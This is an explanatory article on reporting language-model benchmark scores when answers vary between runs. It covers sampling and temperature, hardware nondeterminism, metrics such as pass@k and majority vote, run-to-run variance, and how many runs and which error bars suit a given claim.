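# How to report benchmark scores for language models whose answers vary from run to run

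## Why one model gets many scores on the same benchmark

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers, academic groups and leaderboard operators run models on benchmarks and publish the scores, usually the percentage of tasks solved, which readers use to compare models. But a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so running the benchmark again often gives a different score.

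Evaluators handle variation between runs in different ways. Many run the benchmark once and report the result. Others average several runs or report the best one. Some count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, others only if all of them do. Evaluators can also use a vote or another selection method to choose one answer to submit, or plot the score against the computation spent on answering. The resulting scores can all be correct and still differ by tens of percentage points for the same model.

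### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software that runs the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process until the answer is complete.

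Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less predictable. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing token $j$ is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose the next token can be only one of two, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 84% and 16%, and at temperature 2 they become 60% and 40%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the leading token approaches 100%. "Temperature 0" therefore means that the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

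An answer to a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and one different draw near the start can send everything after it down another path. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Some of the possible answers are correct and the rest are not. Adding up the probabilities of the correct ones gives the task's success probability, $p$:

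$$p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}P(y\mid x)$$

So $p$ is the chance that the grader marks one attempt correct. There are far too many possible texts to compute this sum, so evaluators estimate $p$ by having the model attempt the task repeatedly. $p$ depends on the model and the task, but a different prompt, temperature or grading rule can also change it.

### A table of tasks by attempts

An *attempt* is one try by the model at one task, from prompt to graded answer. A *run* is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. N is the number of tasks, M is the number of attempts the evaluator collects per task, and K is the number of attempts that the reported metric counts. M and K can differ. For example, an evaluator may collect 20 attempts per task and use them to estimate a score for K = 5.

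The results fit into a table with one row per task and one column per run. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, write $X_{ij}$ for the entry for task $i$ in run $j$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of run $j$ is then the average of its column, and the mean score is the average over all the columns:

$$\bar{x}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_{ij}\qquad\qquad \bar{x}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar{x}_j$$

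Averaging along a row instead gives the share of attempts that solved one task, which is an estimate of that task's $p$. Here are invented results for a benchmark with N = 4 and M = 5:

| Task | True p | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
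| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Run score** | | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | **45%** |

Runs 1 and 5 have the same score, but the model solved different tasks in them. With M this small, each row gives only a rough estimate of $p$. The model solved task A in all five runs, although the true $p$ for that task is 0.9. It failed task D in all five runs, which would happen 59% of the time even if $p$ were 0.1.

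### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle make the same prompt produce the same text every time, because the software then always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

Setting the temperature to 0 often does not make a model give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. He gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

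The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, calculating $10^{20} + 0.1 - 10^{20}$ from left to right gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Every token a model produces depends on a huge number of long sums calculated with this kind of rounding.

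The order of those sums depends on how busy the server is. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work through whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the low-level routines, called kernels, split each sum across several cores and combine the partial totals at the end. The same prompt therefore has its sums added in a different order on a busy server than on a quiet one, which can slightly change the logits.

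Tiny rounding differences usually don't change the text, because the most likely token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the recipe then continues from a different ingredient.

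A common earlier explanation was that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the totals depend on that order. He rejects this for ordinary inference (the computation a model does when answering). Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time, and a model's standard computation doesn't need the operations that would make finishing order matter. On this account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same outputs, but a user can't control what other users send.

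Batching is probably not the only reason outputs vary. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model on a single prompt with nothing else in the batch and still got more than one text at temperature 0, until they switched off one vendor-supplied attention routine. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change greedy outputs significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, because they write out long chains of working before they answer, and an early rounding difference can grow over that longer text.

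In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and found that the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%. The score would move by 2.5 percentage points only if all 33 changes went in the same direction, and changes from right to wrong partly cancel those from wrong to right.

The rounding noise is also present at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across repeated computations and found noticeable shifts for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller shifts near 0 and 1. For scoring, a single success probability $p$ can cover both the random draws and the state of the server. At temperature 0, $p$ should be at or near 0 or 1 for most tasks, and in between for tasks where a near-tie decides the answer.

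Some recent commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default value, and adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that a custom temperature has no effect on that model, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their code. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* had already advised against lowering the temperature, warning that values below 1.0 could cause looping or worse results.

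This makes some older advice outdated. Blackwell and colleagues recommended temperature 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts a random generator) to reduce variation. But they already found in 2024 that no combination of settings made all six of their models repeatable. Only a small Llama model on a local Mac always gave the same answers with a fixed seed. They attributed this to the absence of distributed hardware. He's account suggests that it may also be because a private machine has no other users' requests to batch.

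### Agents add further variation

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and submits the final answer. Any of these steps can go differently on another run. A search engine may return other pages, a website may be down, or a program that finished in time on one run may hit its time limit when the machine is busier. The model then continues from different text, so even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can write something different.

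The server's arithmetic can also change an agent's actions. Qi and colleagues took 188 queries from a benchmark of function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate a tool, and varied only the makeup of the batch. The call changed for two queries, or about 1%, not counting any variation in what the tools return. An agent may make dozens of calls in one attempt. If each of 50 calls independently had a 1% chance of changing, about four in ten attempts would contain at least one changed call. This is a rough extrapolation, and many changed calls would still lead to the same outcome.

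### Repeatable inference exists, at a price

Kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size stop other users' requests from affecting a model's answers. He calls these kernels batch-invariant, and with them all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate test, a server with one GPU took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short completions with these kernels, compared with 26 seconds with its default settings.

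Open-source serving software soon adopted the idea as an option. The SGLang engine added a deterministic mode the same month. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for a small model and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also works above temperature 0 if the user attaches a seed to each request. Repeating the request with the same seed then gives the same sampled answer. Another engine, vLLM, has a comparable mode that users have to switch on, and its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels it as beta.

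Deterministic modes can slow larger deployments much more. Xin and colleagues tested two bigger models on four GPUs and found that latency per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM's. The slowdown can also affect users who didn't ask for repeatability. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the throughput of a batch of 11 requests fell by 56% when one of them needed deterministic output.

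Newer designs add much less latency. Detent, proposed by Xin and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the values the engine uses to choose among them, which brings latency down to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, leaves the kernels unchanged and gives the protected request the same shape and position in every batch. One version has less than half the latency of vLLM's mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the batch-invariant kernels that the company uses for both training and inference. The developers built them to help with debugging and keep training consistent, and they call the overhead minimal. Another company that served the same model with ordinary kernels would lose batch invariance, because it comes from the kernels and not the model.

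Even if every run were fully repeatable, an evaluator would still have to decide which score to report. Joshi and colleagues argue against determinism as a general goal because a model defines a distribution over answers, and a single fixed output hides it. Their claim that deterministic inference "kills" reasoning and safety is rather strong, since a user of SGLang's deterministic mode can still sample many answers by changing the seed. But their point holds for benchmark scores. On a task with $p$ = 0.6, a deterministic server with one fixed seed returns the same answer every time, so the evaluator sees a success rate of either 100% or 0%. Determinism does let other people reproduce a whole table of attempts, seed by seed, and check it.

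### Four tasks and six reported numbers

The four tasks in the table above, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, are enough to show how far the reporting methods diverge. The expected share of tasks solved in one attempt is the average of the four probabilities:

$$\frac{0.9+0.6+0.2+0}{4}=\frac{1.7}{4}=42.5\%$$

This quantity is called pass@1. The other common metrics give different values for the same model on the same tasks. Every row except the first shows an expected value, assuming that attempts are independent.

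| Reported number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a single run | 0, 25, 50 or 75% | What share of the tasks did the model solve on this occasion? |
| Mean score (pass@1) | 42.5% | What share does the model solve in one attempt, on average? |
| Best run of 5 | 60.7% | How high is the top score if an evaluator runs the benchmark five times? |
| pass@5 | 66.6% | What share does the model solve at least once in five attempts? |
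| pass^5 | 16.7% | What share does the model solve in all of five attempts? |
| Majority vote of 5 (cons@5) | 43.3% | What share does the model solve if it submits the most common of its five answers? |

No single run can score 42.5%, because each of the four tasks is worth 25 points. No run can reach 100% either, because the model never solves task D.

The best run of 5 and pass@5 are easy to confuse, and here they are only six points apart. The best run's score counts successes from a single pass through the benchmark, while pass@5 counts every task the model solves in at least one of five passes. In the invented results above, the best run scores 50%, but the model solves three of the four tasks (75%) at least once.

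The majority-vote score of 43.3% also assumes that all wrong answers to a task are identical, so the correct answer must appear at least three times in five to win. If the wrong answers differ, two correct answers can be enough, and the score would be higher.

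## Reporting a single run

The most common way to report a benchmark score is to run the benchmark once and publish the share of tasks the model solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards. A single run gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1, provided that the evaluator publishes the first run rather than choosing among several. But readers can't tell from one score how much the result might change if the benchmark were run again.

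### The case for running once

Cost is the main reason to stop at one run. Three runs need roughly three times the model calls and computing capacity of one, as Jarmak notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks with one run each; eight runs each would cost about $320,000. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

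The argument is much weaker for short tasks. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for chip-design code, reports one run per model on its leaderboard. To measure the noise, its developers ran three Anthropic models twice more on all 60 tasks of one track. The extra runs cost $5.63 in total.

Matching older tables, most of which contain single runs, is a poor reason to stop after one run. The average of several runs estimates the same quantity as a single run, pass@1, with less noise. An evaluator who moves from one run to ten can therefore still compare the new scores with the old ones, although the noise in the old ones remains. Replacing pass@1 with pass@5 would make the scores no longer comparable.

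People who are still building a benchmark have a better argument for running each problem once. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that if generating answers is the only expense, trying many problems once is more precise than trying fewer problems repeatedly, because extra problems also reduce the error from the choice of questions. On their coding benchmark, repeats became worthwhile once adding a problem cost more than generating about 3.5 answers. This argument doesn't apply to someone using a finished benchmark, since its size is fixed.

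The remaining argument for reporting a single run is that the noise is often small. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-centred language models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point between runs. Whether that holds elsewhere depends mostly on the number of tasks and how many of them the model solves only some of the time.

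### How far a run can land from the average

An attempt at task $i$ scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is $p_i$, and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p_i(1-p_i)^2+(1-p_i)\,p_i^2=p_i(1-p_i)$$

If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome on one task has no bearing on the outcome on another, their variances add up. The run score is the number of successes divided by N, so the run-to-run standard deviation is

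$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}}{N}$$

When run scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. For the four example tasks, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the result is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{0.09+0.24+0.16+0}}{4}=\frac{0.7}{4}=17.5\ \text{points}$$

The five invented runs of those tasks have a standard deviation of only 11.2 points, so even five runs can give a poor estimate of σ.

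A task contributes most when $p$ is 0.5 and nothing when $p$ is 0 or 1. Setting every $p_i$ to 0.5 therefore gives the highest possible value:

$$\sigma\le\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This ceiling is 9.1 points for 30 tasks, 2.2 for 500 and 0.7 for 5,000. Halving it takes four times as many tasks. It also holds for benchmarks with partial credit, because a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a pass-or-fail score with the same average.

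The score itself gives a tighter limit. For a given average score $s$, the standard deviation is highest when every task has the same success probability, so

$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

A model that averages 90% across runs of a 500-task benchmark has a run-to-run standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. An evaluator can estimate this limit from a single run by using that run's score in place of the average.

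### What repeated runs show

The Jais 3 results fit this pattern. The noisiest benchmark was a 100-question test of long-document reading, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model, compared with a ceiling of 5.0 for 100 questions. On the largest benchmarks, including one with more than 14,000 questions, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less. These figures are rough because each comes from only three runs.

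Some popular mathematics benchmarks have fewer than 100 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports tests of open models on AIME'24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Over ten runs per model, most standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points, and the highest was 8.9. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, most were below 2 points.

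Noise of this size can easily reverse a ranking. On AIME'24, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% (standard deviation 4.8 points), and Open-RS2, the same model with further training, averaged 31.3% (standard deviation 7.7 points). If each were run once, the original model would score higher about four times in ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for benchmarks as small as AIME'24. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), with 30 runs per system, the top model beat the second-best in only 88% of single-run comparisons, and the top reasoning strategy beat the second-best in 77%.

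A small benchmark isn't always noisy, though. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle-physics software, ten locally served models each ran a suite of 28 tasks five times. The standard deviation across a model's five runs averaged 1.3 points and was at most 2.8, far below the ceiling of 9.4. The developers judged one run enough to show the large effect they were studying, the difference between two ways of writing commands, but not enough to rank models separated by only one or two solved tasks.

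The noise stays below the ceiling when a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. An interval that assumed every attempt had the same chance of success was about twice as wide as the run-to-run noise warranted. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent that ran 32 test cases five times. The agent passed a formal check on 15 cases every time, failed it on one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

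The formula can also underestimate how much scores vary between runs. A server fault, a changed time limit or a formatting problem can affect many answers in the same run, so the attempts are no longer independent. One model tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged 12.0% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. Independent attempts would give at most about 1.5 points, so something must have affected many answers together. They also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's average AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters. Some of that difference is probably sampling noise that remained after averaging, but repeating a benchmark on one machine can't reveal differences between machines.

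### Ten runs each on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of this question for agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem.

They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. In each scaffold, it ran at two temperatures, its recommended setting and 0, for a total of 12 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 attempts containing 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average score and run-to-run standard deviation, in percentage points.

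| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. These gaps are about what the formula predicts. All 12 standard deviations are below the 2.2-point ceiling for 500 tasks, and the best and worst of ten draws from a bell curve lie about three standard deviations apart on average. The gap would keep growing with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to quote.

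Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended settings. With only ten runs, each of these figures is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 adds noise. Lowering the temperature can also change what the benchmark measures. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 than at 1.0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings.

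To see where the variation came from, the researchers compared trajectories, the full records of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32.

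In one example, Qwen3-32B made two attempts at temperature 0 to change Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object, which splits long lists into pages. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file that the model assumed was the right one. The file was right, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second attempt searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task. The example shows that a small difference can be followed by a different outcome, but not how often the first difference decides the outcome, because the two attempts also differed in nearly everything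 that came later.

The formula caps the run-to-run standard deviation of a benchmark score at 2.2 points for 500 independent tasks, however long the tasks are. Longer tasks can raise the standard deviation only by moving success probabilities closer to 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the variation to grow as agents take on longer tasks, which may be true of single attempts.

A single run's list of solved tasks is much less stable than its total score. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. About 37% of the tasks therefore had mixed results. The total score still had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Someone who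 uses one run to study which tasks a model can solve will misclassify many of them, even if the total is close to the average.

### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

The difference between two agents' scores includes the noise of both. If each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this study, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would then score at least 2 points apart about a third of the time, and at least 3 points apart about one time in six. Many papers claim improvements of this size from a single run.

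Averaging M runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $\sigma\sqrt{2/M}$. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how large M must be to detect a true improvement of Δ points under two conditions. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when the agents are equal, and it should notice a real improvement 80% of the time. On a bell curve these conditions correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, so Δ must be at least 2.8 times the standard deviation of the difference. Solving for M gives

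$$M\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The next table gives the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that they measured.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent (4,500 attempts), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs (18,000 attempts). The calculation assumes that run scores follow a bell curve. Of the 12 configurations, 11 passed a standard test of this assumption, but with ten runs the test could detect only a large departure.

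Jarmak proposes a simpler rule, which is to measure the run-to-run spread and disregard any difference smaller than that. This is a sensible minimum, but it is lenient. If the spread means one standard deviation, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by more than that nearly half the time.

### When one run is enough

Setting M to 1 in the formula gives the smallest improvement that one run of each model will usually detect, which is about four standard deviations. The values below use the ceiling $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, so they are the worst case for independent attempts.

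| Tasks in the benchmark | Highest σ | Gap that one run each will usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 36 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 20 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |

With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of the SWE-bench Verified study, the detectable gap is 5.9 points. One run was therefore enough to show that Devstral-2 does far better in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, a difference of almost 29 points, but not enough to support a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points. One run is also enough when the reader needs only a rough idea of the score, or when the benchmark has several thousand questions and the models aren't within a few points of each other.

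Some evaluators choose the number of runs partly by benchmark size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one run for most question sets with 1,000 to 6,000 items and three to five runs for most sets with 40 to 294. Cost seems to explain some of the exceptions, such as AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office-work tasks that gets one run even though it carries 15% of the weight in the company's overall index. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *GateTruth* recommends at least three runs per model for future versions of its leaderboard.

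An evaluator who can run a small benchmark only once can still publish an upper limit on the run-to-run standard deviation next to the score. The limit is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, where $s$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ is the number of tasks. If an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, the evaluator would report a score of 60% with a run-to-run standard deviation of up to about 7 points.

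## Reporting the average of several runs with an error bar

An evaluator who can run a benchmark more than once can publish the average score and say how uncertain it is. The usual argument for this is that a benchmark score estimates how often the model succeeds in one attempt, so it should rest on enough attempts to be stable and come with a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics that many later papers build on. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats evaluations as experiments and recommends reporting a standard error next to every score.

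### The average of M runs estimates pass@1

The expected score of one attempt at task $i$ is $p_i$, and so is that of the average of M attempts. Averaging over the tasks gives

$$E[\text{avg@}M]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i=\text{pass@1}$$

M does not appear on the right-hand side, so a reader who sees "pass@1 = 62%" can't tell how many runs it rests on.

The runs must use the settings the score is meant to describe. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026) compared greedy decoding with the average of 50 runs at a temperature of 0.7. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% over the 50 runs. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 71.1%. Sampling noise in an average of 50 runs should be less than 0.3 points here, much smaller than either difference, so a greedy run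 was a poor substitute for the average.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A score varies from run to run, and it also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, because some tasks are harder than others. To include both effects, Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Across that pool, $p$ has variance $\text{Var}(p)$.

Take one task and average M independent attempts at it. For a given $p$, the variance of that average is $p(1-p)/M$. The law of total variance adds the variance of $p$ itself to the expected value of this sampling variance. The benchmark score averages N independent tasks, which divides the sum by N:

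$$\text{Var}(\text{avg@}M)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p)+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{M}\right)$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

With M = 1, the two terms add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of $p$. The standard error of a single run is then $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}$, regardless of how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The run-to-run standard deviation can't exceed this value, because run-to-run noise is only one part of the total variance.

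Miller works through a case in which $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Var}(p)=\frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{4}=\frac{1}{12}\qquad\qquad E[p(1-p)]=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{6}$$

The next table shows how the uncertainty falls as M grows, using a benchmark of 100 tasks for the standard errors.

| Attempts per task (M) | Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]/M | Standard error, both sources | Standard error, answers only |
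|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 1/9 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2.9 points | 0 |

Unlimited attempts at 100 tasks give the same precision as one attempt at each of 300 tasks. With 400 attempts in total, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while trying 400 tasks once each gives 2.5. Repeated attempts therefore can't replace more tasks when the aim is to learn about a general ability.

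On multiple-choice tests where the model answers with a single token, an evaluator can remove the sampling term without repeated runs. The software can directly read the probability of the correct token, which is $p$. This doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove the noise. In a true-or-false test with $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature 0 turns every $p$ above 0.5 into 1 and every $p$ below it into 0. The sampling term disappears, but $\text{Var}(p)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than for one ordinary run. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if $p$ is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

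### These tasks, or tasks like them

The last two columns of the table give different standard errors. The *fixed-task standard error* covers only the variation in the model's answers, so it measures the uncertainty in the model's pass@1 on exactly these tasks. The *new-task standard error* also covers the choice of tasks, so it measures the uncertainty in the model's pass@1 on tasks like these. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, calls these two pass@1 values "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

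Both standard errors come from the same table of attempts. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of attempts that solved task $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average score, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{M-1}}\qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-\bar x)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

The invented results with four tasks and five runs average 45%, with a fixed-task standard error of 7.9 points and a new-task standard error of 22 points. The five runs give a fair amount of information about these four tasks but very little about others like them. Calculating the fixed-task standard error takes at least two runs, but the new-task standard error needs only one, so it can be reported even with a single-run score.

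An evaluator could also estimate the fixed-task error from the standard deviation of the M run scores, but this wastes information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 tasks, each with $p$ = 0.5. The variance estimate from run scores was itself about 500 times as variable as the one from individual tasks. However, run scores can reveal a fault that affected a whole run. The task-by-task formula assumes that no such fault occurred.

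Treating all M × N attempts as one large independent sample is a common mistake. It gives a variance of $\bar x(1-\bar x)/(MN)$, which is wrong for both targets. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval calculated this way was about twice as wide as the run-to-run noise warranted. For new problems, the same interval was only about half as wide as it should have been.

The choice between the two error bars can matter a great deal. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports simulations of agents that operate a computer. It builds intervals with the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the observed results. Resampling only the runs gave a nominal 95% interval that contained the true general score 17% of the time. Resampling the starting configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

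Wang argues that error bars should nearly always account for the choice of tasks. Wang calls the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they cover only variation between runs. Wang makes exceptions when the specific tasks are what matters, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem.

The new-task error is right for claims about ability, but a leaderboard entry can also be a narrower claim about a named set of tasks, such as "model A solves more of Terminal-Bench than model B". The fixed-task error is correct for that claim. The weakness of the new-task error is that few benchmarks are random samples from a larger set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the 100 most recent public problems on one website, and they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a sample from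 a larger population. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two errors by publishing both with labels.

### How much repeats help in practice

Dividing the variance at M = 1 by the variance with unlimited attempts gives the most that repeats can achieve:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{avg@}1)}{\text{Var}(\text{avg@}\infty)}=1+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)}$$

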